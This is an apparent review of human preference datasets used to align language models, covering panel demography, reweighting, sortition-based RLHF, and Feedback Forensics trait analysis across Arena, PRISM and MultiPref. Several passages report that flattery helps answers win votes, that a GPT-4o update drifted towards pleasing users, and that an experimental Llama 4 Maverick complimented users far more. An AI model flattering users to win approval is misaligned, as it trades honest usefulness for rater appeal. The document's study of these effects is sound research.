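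The shared prompts may understate how much people disagree. Llama generated them, starting with 1,146 in English that professionals then translated. Its instructions excluded politics, health and human rights, which left topics such as travel, writing and careers. Annotators could raise more divisive subjects in their own prompts, but usually only one person annotated each of those.

The researchers wanted annotators to resemble the users of generative AI in each country, but recruitment fell short:

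| Country | Annotators | Men | Aged 55 or over | At most secondary education | In balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 69% | 4% | 15% | 775 |
| Brazil | 703 | 56% | 8% | 17% | 575 |
| United States | 672 | 55% | 12% | 8% | 350 |
| Italy | 531 | 56% | 9% | 16% | 290 |
| France | 505 | 50% | 8% | 7% | 225 |

Annotators over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The balanced subsets come within five percentage points of their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, or within ten for the oldest group in France and Italy. They are not balanced by education or politics. All annotators needed some English, because they read the instructions and wrote their explanations in English. The Hindi comparisons therefore exclude Indians who speak only Hindi.

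### One model's idea of diversity

Using a single model to write the answers changes which preferences the dataset can measure. Movva and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Community Alignment, found that the dataset's answers differ mainly in content and values, while PRISM's differ more in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment is therefore better for learning what kind of advice people want than for learning when they would accept a refusal.

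The range of values on offer also depends on which views Llama includes when prompted for diverse answers. If it omits a view, annotators cannot choose it, however many answers it generates together. It might also write a religious answer so clumsily that believers reject it, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn that believers dislike religious answers.

Zhang and colleagues chose their two dimensions in advance and tested their method only on those. They acknowledge that their evidence for negatively-correlated sampling is weaker than their evidence against ordinary sampling, since people's preferences vary in many other ways. The dataset's instruction specifies only "diverse values", so the answers can differ along other dimensions, but the experiments did not measure how well the answers cover those dimensions.

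Many of these answers are also ones that models rarely write in normal use. A reward model may learn from Community Alignment that some people like traditional answers, but reinforcement learning can only reward what the language model writes. If only 4% of its answers are traditional, there are few to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in their experiment by training the model to imitate the preferred answers before reinforcement learning. A developer who used the dataset only to train a reward model would not get the benefit of that imitation step.

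*PLURAL* (2026) describes a way to build preference data from a values survey instead of from the answers a chatbot happens to offer. A language model turns each person's survey responses and demographic profile into prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. This can cover values that chatbots seldom express unprompted. But the survey participants never saw those answers, so the preferences are a model's predictions of what they would have chosen.

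## HUMAINE: a stratified panel and how much demographics explain

HUMAINE focuses on who compares the answers, whereas Community Alignment varied the answers themselves. Its organisers use a stratified panel, recruiting people from each of a set list of groups instead of taking whoever turns up. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States compared 28 language models, and that their preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. An update in June 2026 found that a person's background reveals very little about how that person judges. Both findings can be true, because a difference too small to matter for one person can still show up in the average of thousands.

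All three authors work for Prolific, the recruitment site that also supplied the participants for MultiPref and PRISM. Prolific sells access to participants and, in its *Product Updates*, offers the expertise gained from HUMAINE to customers who train and evaluate AI models. The company therefore benefits from evidence that it matters who does the judging. It has released the votes but keeps the conversations private, so outsiders can check the rankings but not the findings that depend on what people and models wrote.

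### The panel and the conversations

The panel has 22 groups: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Everyone belongs to several groups and could take part once for each.

Participants chose their own topic and typed into a single box, which sent every message to two unnamed models. They had to write at least three messages before they could vote, and the median conversation had six turns. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour. A small language model checked for one-word or copied messages, and the researchers removed people who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

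Sending the same messages to both models keeps the two conversations comparable. It also makes them slightly artificial, because a follow-up that answers a question in one model's reply may not fit the other's reply. People wanted information in 71.5% of conversations and technical help in only 2.4%. Health was the most common subject.

Participants then chose a winner or a tie on five questions, covering task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, trust and safety, and the overall winner. The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 scales, many of which measured nearly the same thing. The five final questions also overlap, since a single factor explains 65% of the variation in the answers. As in MultiPref, participants may have picked an overall winner first and then answered the other questions to match.

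### Ties on safety, disagreement by age

Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations seldom test their safety. HUMAINE's votes are therefore poor data for training a model to be safe.

To include ties, the researchers used an extended version of the Bradley–Terry model:

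P(A wins) = e^d / (e^d + e^(−d) + t)

P(tie) = t / (e^d + e^(−d) + t)

Here d is A's lead over B, and t reflects how readily people call a tie on that question. For two evenly matched models, a t of 0.22 produces 10% ties and a t of 3.7 produces 65%. If A has a lead of 0.5, the results are:

| Tendency to tie | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (t = 0.22) | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| High (t = 3.7) | 28% | 62% | 10% |

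A wins 2.7 times as often as B in both rows, but with the higher tendency to tie, it takes about 2.4 times as many votes to get the same number of decisive ones.

Model A's lead combines its general advantage with adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The fit pulls these adjustments towards zero where there is little data, so that a lucky run in a small group is not mistaken for a strong preference.

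Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did best with older people. Older people were also slightly more likely to call a tie when choosing the overall winner (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

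Ranks can make small differences look large, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Participants also chose their own topics, as in PRISM, so the age groups may have asked for different things. HUMAINE cannot show that a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old would disagree about the same pair of answers.

The fit also treats the effects of age, ethnicity and politics as additive. When the researchers checked this using tie rates, particular combinations of two traits accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation between groups. Some combinations had very little data. For example, there were only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

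### Reweighting the panel to match the population

HUMAINE deliberately recruits many people from small groups, so a plain average would give those groups more influence than their share of the population warrants. Post-stratification corrects for this by reweighting answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population.

Suppose group A casts 80% of the votes but makes up only half of the population, and group B makes up the other half. If 60% of A and 30% of B prefer a certain model, its support is

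- before reweighting: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%
- after reweighting: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

The weighting turns the model's win into a loss, although no votes changed. Each vote from group B now counts four times as much as a vote from group A. This makes the result less precise, because chance variation among a few voters has more influence. A thousand votes weighted this way give about the same precision as 640 from a sample with the right proportions.

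HUMAINE applies the same idea to its scores. It takes a model's general score and adds the average of the group adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the population. Petrova and colleagues call these weights census data, although neither country's census records which party people support.

Reweighting works only if the members of each group who take part resemble those who don't. Suppose half of group B would never join an online panel, and only 10% of those people would prefer the model. Support in group B as a whole is then 20%, and the true figure for the population is 40%, not 45%. People over 55 who do paid studies on Prolific are probably more at ease with computers than others their age. Samples matched to the census from the start, such as PRISM's UK and US samples, have the same weakness.

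### Predicting one person's choice

Prolific's June 2026 update, *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes that named a winner. Prolific first tried to predict, from the conversation alone, which model a person would choose. Its best predictors were right about 66% of the time. Having a language model read both sides and pick the winner changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, even when the model was also given the same person's past reasoning. Most of the difficulty came from close contests, where the two answers looked alike on everything Prolific could measure.

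The remaining third of choices may depend on tastes that Prolific could not detect, or people may be inconsistent. To find out, Prolific plans to have the same people judge the same pairs twice. If HUMAINE's voters would repeat only 68% of their choices, as in the small experiment described earlier, even someone who knew their tastes perfectly could predict only about 80% of their votes.

Prolific then looked at how people decide. In about 42% of votes, the winner was ahead on nearly every quality and behind on none. In 41%, the winner led on some qualities and tied on the rest, and in 17% people chose a model they had rated worse on at least one quality. Individuals repeated their own pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict.

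Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of how people judge. In the more detailed results, demographic group explained about 1% of the variation in how much people wrote in their optional comments. Its association with patterns of judgement was 0.05 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Neither figure directly measures how well someone's background predicts which model they will choose.

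Prolific could not predict people's choices from their past choices, which seems to conflict with the Arena study by Fradkin and colleagues, who estimate that 53% of users have a different best model than the average user does. But only 2,386 of HUMAINE's participants had made five or more comparisons, and five may be too few to learn someone's tastes. The Arena simulation used 40 comparisons per person and did not test the method on real individuals.

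### Small differences that add up

Suppose two groups of equal size choose between models X and Y. X gets 52% of the votes in the first group and 48% in the second. Someone who knows a voter's group can guess the choice correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Group membership explains only 0.02² / 0.25, or 0.16%, of the variance in votes.

With 10,000 voters in each group, however, each percentage has a standard error of half a point. The four-point gap is clearly real, and X ranks above Y in one group and below it in the other. If several other models are almost level with them, X may move several places. With 100 voters in each group, the standard error would be five points, and the gap would be too small to distinguish from chance.

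In this example, even an explained share of 1% would correspond to a noticeable gap, with 55% support in one group and 45% in the other. HUMAINE has such differences between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT chat models rank three or four places higher in the UK.

A developer who had to offer everyone the same model would lose little by choosing X. In the second group, 52% of people would get the model they like less, compared with 48% with Y.

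Larger differences may justify offering more than one model. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided Arena's votes by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single choice overall but did less well in some languages. Choosing at random among four models, with calculated probabilities, raised the lowest win rate across the language groups.

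### How much flattery helps

Prolific also measured how qualities such as flattery related to winning. A language model scored each side of a conversation for these qualities, and Prolific calculated how the odds of winning changed when one side scored one standard deviation higher than the other. It did this once with all votes pooled and once adjusting for each model's overall strength.

| Where one side scored higher | Change in odds, votes pooled | Change in odds, models held fixed | Chance of winning an otherwise even match, models held fixed |
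|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | +49% | +28% | 56% |
| Flattery | +33% | +12% | 53% |
| Length | −6% | −4% | 49% |

Flattery helps an answer win, but less than usefulness does. Prolific also counted about 2.5 wins by answers that were more effective but neither longer nor more flattering for every win by an answer that was longer or more flattering but less effective.

The gap between the pooled figure of 33% and the adjusted figure of 12% matters for training. It implies that the more flattering models also tended to win for other reasons. Prolific attributes the gap to weak models that happen to flatter, but weak models usually lose, so if they flattered most, the pooled figure would be lower than the adjusted one.

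Prolific warns that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn a bonus for flattery more than twice as large as flattery's true effect. This could happen if the reward model attributed to flattery some of the popularity that flattering models owe to other qualities. Prolific did not train a reward model to test this. Even the smaller, true effect could be a problem, because preference tuning exaggerates small advantages. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed how far a model can drift towards pleasing its users.

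Both models received the same messages, so users could not have drawn more flattery from one model by writing to it more warmly. But no one varied the flattery while keeping the rest of the answer the same, so people may have voted for some other feature of the flattering answers.

### DICES: the same conversations, judged by everyone

An older Google dataset, DICES, avoids the problem of people choosing different topics. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people judge conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the more balanced part of the dataset, 123 Americans each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements of each reply.

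The DICES raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and the rest were unsure. Because the raters did not choose between two answers, DICES is not a preference dataset in the sense used here.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Seventy percent of the 23 Black raters judged the reply unsafe, but only 36% of the 25 White raters did. A panel with few Black members could easily have rated it safe. However, the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and a few gaps that large could arise by chance among 350 conversations.

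The wider analysis covers 252 people and 1,340 conversations, including a second set judged in the US and India. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself after adjustment for the other characteristics, but some combinations did. East Asian women, for instance, were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Age also had a strong effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. Its text reports fewer "safe" ratings from older people, while a figure caption reports fewer "unsafe" ones.

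The analysis includes more than 100,000 ratings but not many people. Only 24 raters, men and women combined, were Asian but not South Asian, so the result for East Asian women rests on perhaps a dozen people. Having each of them judge hundreds more conversations would reveal more about them but little about other East Asian women.

Safety verdicts in DICES also depend on who sets the standard. Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters in 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose the label "unsafe" although the majority considered the conversation safe. A demographically balanced panel would therefore have been more lenient than the experts.

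### Newer studies of group differences

How much demographics matter seems to depend on what people are judging. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several datasets and finds that demographics predict ratings only weakly in DICES. Age is a stronger predictor for toxic comments and doctor-patient conversations.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias and Model Explanation* (2025) examined how annotators labeled tweets as sexist or not. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, and demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%. Annotators' gender and age made no significant difference, but their ethnicity and region did.

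For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people, mostly from the US and the UK, what someone should do in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a worried manager should admit their fear to the team. Ten people judged each dilemma. People were almost evenly split on some dilemmas, but age, gender and nationality groups chose much the same way overall, so most of the disagreement was within the groups.

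The evidence on which models people prefer is also mixed. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of marketing ideas, found that model rankings did not change significantly with age or gender. Its British participants tended to favour a DeepSeek model and its American participants OpenAI's o3, whereas in HUMAINE Americans ranked DeepSeek higher than British participants did. The tasks and model versions differed, so a national preference in one study may not hold in another.

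Someone's beliefs can predict their judgments better than their demographic categories do. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about a US election. Their political ideology was associated with whether they labelled posts as speculation (Cramér's V = 0.27), while no association with education exceeded 0.13. An association of 0.27 still leaves plenty of disagreement among people with the same ideology.

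The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a description of each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding annotators' demographic groups to a model would help it predict how individuals label toxic content, and found no significant improvement.

### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a panel that matches the population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) apply sortition to preference tuning with PRISM's ratings. They set quotas for seven characteristics of US adults: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could satisfy all the quotas had 145 members.

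Many panels would meet the quotas. The researchers' algorithm assigns each of these panels a probability so that the person least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible. This gives people with rare combinations of characteristics a reasonable chance of taking part.

The first scheme, Hard Panel, draws one panel and trains only on its members' choices. The second, Soft Panel, keeps everyone's choices but weights each person by their chance of being selected. Someone with a 40% chance counts eight times as much as someone with a 5% chance. If πᵢ is person i's chance of selection and Lᵢ is the average loss on that person's choices, the quantity to minimise is

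(1/145) × (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ)

This is also the average Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery might draw. Soft Panel therefore has the same target as Hard Panel but does not depend on which panel the lottery draws.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared the two schemes against training on all of PRISM and training on its census-matched US subset. They based the test on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had drawn up and voted on for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers.

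| Training data | People | Pairs | Passes through the data | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | About 20 | 1 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | About 12 | 2 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| All of PRISM | 1,394, unweighted | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |

With the largest model, Hard Panel beat training on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time and training on the US subset 57.6% of the time. Soft Panel beat training on all of PRISM only 52.0% of the time. The untrained model came last, and the order was the same for the two smaller models.

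Sana and colleagues conclude that a representative panel brings a model closer to the public's values, but the table suggests that repeated training on the same pairs could explain the result instead. All the models received the same number of training updates, so those with less data trained on each pair more often, and the models with the least data did best. If representativeness were the main cause, Soft Panel should have come close to Hard Panel, since both have the same target on average.

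The researchers retrained the models for Hard Panel and the US subset with fewer updates, so they changed about as much as the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps narrowed slightly. But the Hard Panel model still made about 12 passes through its data, compared with two for Soft Panel. Training on data from 145 people chosen purely at random would have been a better control, but the paper reports no such test. The researchers also used only one draw of the panel, whose members may have happened to suit the test.

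The comparison behind Soft Panel's two-point gain is fairer because both models used the same pairs. But Soft Panel also gives people equal influence, apart from the lottery weights, however many comparisons they supplied. Training on all of PRISM did not, so part of the gain could come from this change.

It is also unclear how well the panel represented Americans, since only 56 of its 145 members lived in the United States and 27 lived in the UK. A British Christian could fill a place in the quota for American Christians, although the two may disagree about guns or health care. Sana and colleagues accepted this to have enough people to choose from. Because GPT-5.2 did all the judging, the experiment doesn't show whether Americans would prefer the resulting model.

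### Does demographic balance represent values?

Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values", and a simple example shows why. Suppose 40% of people in every age, ethnic and political group hold some value, such as a strong distrust of technology, and that those people are half as likely as others to join an online study. Their share of the participants will be

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 25%

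Because this view is underrepresented equally in every group, demographic quotas and weighting cannot correct the shortfall. Correcting it would require asking participants about the view itself and knowing from an outside survey how common it is in the population. That survey would also need to reach people who distrust technology.

Balance does help when a group shares an experience that others lack, as the lynching example suggests. Census categories are also practical, because they have reliable population figures and participants can report them in a minute. Fairness is another argument for balance. If a developer uses people's judgements to shape a product for everyone, a group can reasonably object to being left out, even if its members would have voted like everyone else.

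Prolific now plans to measure participants' psychology, their attitudes to AI and how they make decisions. It expects these measures to be more helpful in explaining how people judge than in explaining which model they choose. Its modest target is to beat the association of about 0.1 found for demographics. Until such measures are shown to work, a balanced panel protects against leaving out whole groups, but it may still miss some of the range of opinion within each group.

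## The same traits measured in Arena, MultiPref and PRISM

Researchers have analysed each of these datasets differently, which makes their findings hard to compare. Arena's team, for instance, fitted weights for length and lists, while PRISM's creators asked participants what had influenced them. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured the same 40 traits in samples from Arena, MultiPref and PRISM. In all three, people tended to choose longer and more structured answers. Preferences varied more between the datasets on politeness, casual language and refusals.

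### From marks to a strength score

The method starts with pairs of answers and a record of which one a person chose. For each pair, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash marks which answer shows more of each trait, such as length, friendliness or confidence, or marks that the trait doesn't apply. The software then counts how often people chose the answer Gemini marked.

It turns this count into Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement fixed at 50% because Gemini sees the two answers in random order. Kappa is then 2 × agreement − 1. The final score, called strength, also takes into account how often the trait comes up:

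strength = kappa × share of pairs in which the trait applies

In the Arena sample, one answer had more structured formatting in 71% of pairs, and voters chose that answer about 62% of the time. Kappa is 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 0.24, and the strength is 0.24 × 0.71, or 0.17. In 100 pairs without ties, the more formatted answer would win 44 times and lose 27 times, and the answers in the other 29 pairs would not differ in formatting. The strength is the difference between 44 and 27, divided by 100. A negative strength means that people tended to choose the answer with less of the trait.

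Multiplying by the share of pairs stops rare traits from dominating the results. For example, one answer was more offensive than the other in only 70 of the 10,000 Arena pairs, so the trait's strength is just 0.005, even though voters chose the more offensive answer in 87% of those pairs.

However, a low strength can hide a clear preference. Formatting has a strength of only 0.09 in PRISM, about half Arena's figure, because the answers differed in formatting in just 20% of pairs. In those pairs, PRISM's participants chose the more formatted answer 73% of the time, more often than Arena's voters did.

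### What people chose

| The answer… | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| is more concise | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| gives more examples | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| is more confident | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| is more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| is more formal | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
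| is more casual | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| raises more ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| is more evasive | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| refuses | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

The Arena sample consists of English conversations from June to August 2024. Formatting and length rank highest, but their confidence intervals overlap, so either could be first. Voters also favoured answers that Gemini marked as more correct or more confident. They tended to reject answers that were concise or evasive, or that admitted more uncertainty (−0.05).

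PRISM's participants liked confidence and apparent correctness about as much as Arena's voters did, and liked length somewhat more. Unlike Arena's voters, they preferred polite, formal language and disliked casual language. MultiPref's annotators also preferred politeness but didn't share the dislike of casual language.

The strengths for refusals look similar across the three datasets, but people chose refusals at different rates. When only one answer refused, or one refused more than the other, Arena's voters chose the refusal about one time in eight, PRISM's participants about a third of the time, and MultiPref's annotators 59% of the time. These pairs made up 5% to 16% of each sample.

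### Experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4 Turbo

In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs, so differences in prompts or answers cannot explain differences between the two groups. The dataset also includes GPT-4 Turbo's choice for each pair. Findeis and colleagues divided the human labels into four sets, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, with one label per pair in each set.

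| The answer… | Experts (two sets) | Crowdworkers (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| is more formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

The sets differed most on these five traits, but the direction of preference on each trait was the same in every set. Experts chose the longer answer about 66% of the time, crowdworkers 69% and GPT-4 Turbo 70%. The gap between experts and crowdworkers on length is too large to be chance, since two sets from the same kind of annotator never differed by more than 0.02. GPT-4 Turbo differed from the others more on formality and bold text than on length.

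Findeis and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers, and GPT-4 Turbo even more so, may follow simpler rules, which a list of simple traits captures better. Noise in the experts' choices could produce the same pattern. In Cai and Li's formula for careless voters, random choices shrink every preference by the same proportion, and the experts' preferences are indeed 12% to 16% weaker than the crowdworkers' on four of the five traits. But the experts may instead have cared more about something that isn't on the list. They would then sometimes have chosen a short, plain answer for that reason, which would make all the listed traits look weaker.

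### How reliable are the AI's marks?

Two of the paper's authors labelled ten traits in 101 Arena pairs without seeing Gemini's labels. They first decided whether a trait applied and then which answer showed more of it. On average, Gemini's labels matched their combined labels 80% of the time on whether a trait applied. When both sets of labels marked a trait as applying, they picked the same answer 88% of the time.

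Agreement varied widely between traits. Gemini picked the same answer as the authors 95% of the time for length and 89% for formatting, but only 64% for factual correctness. The authors agreed with each other 90% of the time on factual correctness, so the trait was not simply too vague to judge.

Random errors in the marks would make people's preferences look weaker than they are. If a share a of the marks is right, then

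measured kappa = (2a − 1) × true kappa

The measured kappa would be 90% of the true one for length but only 28% for factual correctness. Arena's measured kappa for factual correctness is 0.35, so the true value would have to be 1.25, but kappa cannot exceed 1.

One explanation is that the human check was too small. Gemini found a difference in correctness in 30% of the full Arena sample, which would be about 30 of the 101 pairs. The other explanation is that Gemini's errors are not random, because the features that impress voters also make Gemini more likely to judge an answer correct. The score of 0.11 would then partly measure how much voters like answers that seem correct.

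Scores for tone can depend heavily on which model does the annotating. Findeis and colleagues had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeat some of Gemini's annotations, though only on comparisons between newer models and GPT-4o, not on the three human datasets. Where both annotators found a statistically significant difference, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time, but their scores for politeness and casual language could differ widely. Gemini rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers much politer than GPT-4o's (0.47), while Claude rated them less polite (−0.22). GPT-5.1 Chat scored 0.03 for casual language with Gemini and 0.63 with Claude. These traits set PRISM apart from Arena, so that finding needs checking with a second annotator.

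Even the result for length differed between tools. On 1,000 MultiPref pairs, VibeCheck, a similar tool, found almost no preference for longer answers among experts, while Feedback Forensics, using the same AI judge, gave a strength of 0.23. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Length, at least, can be measured without an AI, and LMSYS counted tokens and found that Arena voters preferred longer answers.

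### Traits that come together

Answers with more formatting also tend to be longer. In Findeis's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), Gemini's marks for these two traits in Arena have a kappa of 0.60, so Gemini picks the same answer for both in about 80% of the pairs where both apply. Its marks for confidence and factual correctness have a kappa of 0.59. This could be because confident answers are more often right, or because Gemini is more likely to mark them as correct even when they aren't.

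Feedback Forensics scores each trait separately, so its score for formatting may partly reflect length, and its score for length may partly reflect formatting. LMSYS avoided this by putting both traits into one formula, and most of the apparent preference for lists disappeared. Formatting's first place in the Arena results is therefore weak evidence that voters care about formatting itself.

The conciseness result adds little to the length result. When Gemini marked a difference in both, it almost always marked the longer answer as less concise. The strengths for length and conciseness differ mainly because Gemini found a difference in length in 96% of Arena pairs but in conciseness in only 47%. The marks also don't record how large a difference is, so a few extra words count as much as an extra page.

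The scores also don't adjust for which model wrote an answer. If better models format more, formatting will look more popular than it is. When Prolific made such an adjustment in HUMAINE, the apparent benefit of flattery shrank by more than half.

The scores also don't show which traits people meant to reward. Someone who picks the longer answer because it contains the one fact they needed adds as much to the score for length as someone who enjoys long answers.

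### Different people or different prompts?

Prompts alone can change the results as much as switching datasets does. Findeis's thesis divides Arena's votes by writing task:

| The answer… | Professional emails | CVs and cover letters | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| is more concise | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| is more formal | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

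The strength for length differs by 0.23 between emails and songs, more than the 0.18 gap between Arena and MultiPref. The email and song votes all come from the same site, although different visitors may ask for each. The thesis selected the traits that differed most and gives no confidence intervals for them, so chance may have widened the gaps.

Some differences between the datasets come from the candidate responses alone. Models in PRISM were asked for short answers, which left little room for formatting. The two answers differed in how much bold or italics they used in only 2% of PRISM pairs, compared with 60% of Arena pairs. The near-zero strength for bold text in PRISM (0.01) therefore does not mean that participants were indifferent to it. PRISM's answers also come from models available in late 2023, and Arena's from models available in mid-2024.

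Researchers also form the pairs differently. PRISM's participants rated several answers at once, and according to the Feedback Forensics web app, each PRISM pair contains the chosen answer and one of three rejected ones. This is harmless if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the odds of one answer being preferred to another then depend only on those two answers' scores.

Prompts probably account for much of the difference on ethics and refusals. One answer raised more ethical considerations than the other in 48% of PRISM pairs but 19% of Arena pairs, which is unsurprising because PRISM asked for conversations about values and controversies. A refusal is often a good reply to MultiPref's adversarial prompts, and judging harmlessness first may have made its annotators more sympathetic to refusals.

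Politeness is the trait most likely to reflect a real difference between annotators. When one answer was politer, Arena's voters chose it about half the time, PRISM's participants 63% of the time and MultiPref's annotators about 70%. PRISM and MultiPref have very different prompts, but both used paid participants recruited through Prolific, while Arena relies on volunteers. However, Arena's voters may care less about politeness because they more often want help with a task. Separating these explanations would require volunteers and paid participants to judge the same pairs of answers.

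### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The same method can compare two models by counting how often the answer with more of a trait came from one model, instead of how often people chose it. Findeis and colleagues used this to compare the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released with the experimental version on Arena. They took the prompts and the experimental version's answers from battles Arena had published, had the released version answer the same prompts, and used Gemini to mark which answer in each pair had more of each trait.

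A strength of 0.97 for length means the experimental version gave the longer answer in at least 97% of pairs. The next table compares these differences with the 2024 Arena votes. Its last column shows how often voters chose the answer with more of the trait when the two answers differed on it.

| The answer… | Experimental against released version | Strength in 2024 Arena votes | Chosen by Arena voters |
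|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.97 | 0.16 | 58% |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.08 | 57% |
| is more enthusiastic | 0.95 | 0.03 | 59% |
| engages more actively with the user | 0.95 | 0.01 | 51% |
| uses more personal pronouns | 0.94 | −0.01 | 49% |
| compliments the user more | 0.92 | 0.02 | 57% |
| is more casual | 0.83 | 0.02 | 60% |
| is more formal | −0.37 | 0.03 | 53% |
| is more concise | −0.75 | −0.09 | 40% |

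By strength alone, only length, bold text and the lack of conciseness match what voters rewarded, but the last column shows a closer match. Enthusiasm has a low strength in the 2024 votes mainly because the answers differed on it in just 18% of pairs. In those pairs, it helped about as much as length did, so a model that is more enthusiastic than its opponent in nearly every battle could benefit nearly every time. Active engagement and personal pronouns brought no clear advantage, although the experimental version had far more of both.

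The advantages in the last column cannot be added together, because a longer answer is often also more formatted and more enthusiastic. The votes also predate the experimental version by more than half a year. The competing models had changed by then, and voters' tastes may have changed too. Arena's own analysis of tone, from April 2025, found that neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative, which is a stronger sign that expressiveness helped.

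A more direct test would use Feedback Forensics on the votes from the experimental version's own battles to measure which traits went with winning. Findeis and colleagues used those battles only to compare the two versions of Maverick, so their results show how the versions differed but not which differences won votes.

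## Where preference datasets contradict one another

Feedback Forensics scores only the traits on its list, so it cannot detect other preferences. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues instead used software to find differences between answers, then worked out what those differences were. Across seven preference datasets, a few preferences, such as one for direct answers, appeared almost everywhere, while others reversed from one dataset to another. Refusals usually lose in Arena, but refusing a violent or illegal request is an advantage in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Training on both datasets may therefore reward and penalise much the same behaviour.

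### Finding features without a list

The method starts from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,536 here) that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues computed an embedding for each of the two responses and subtracted one from the other. The result records how the responses differ, but people can't interpret the numbers.

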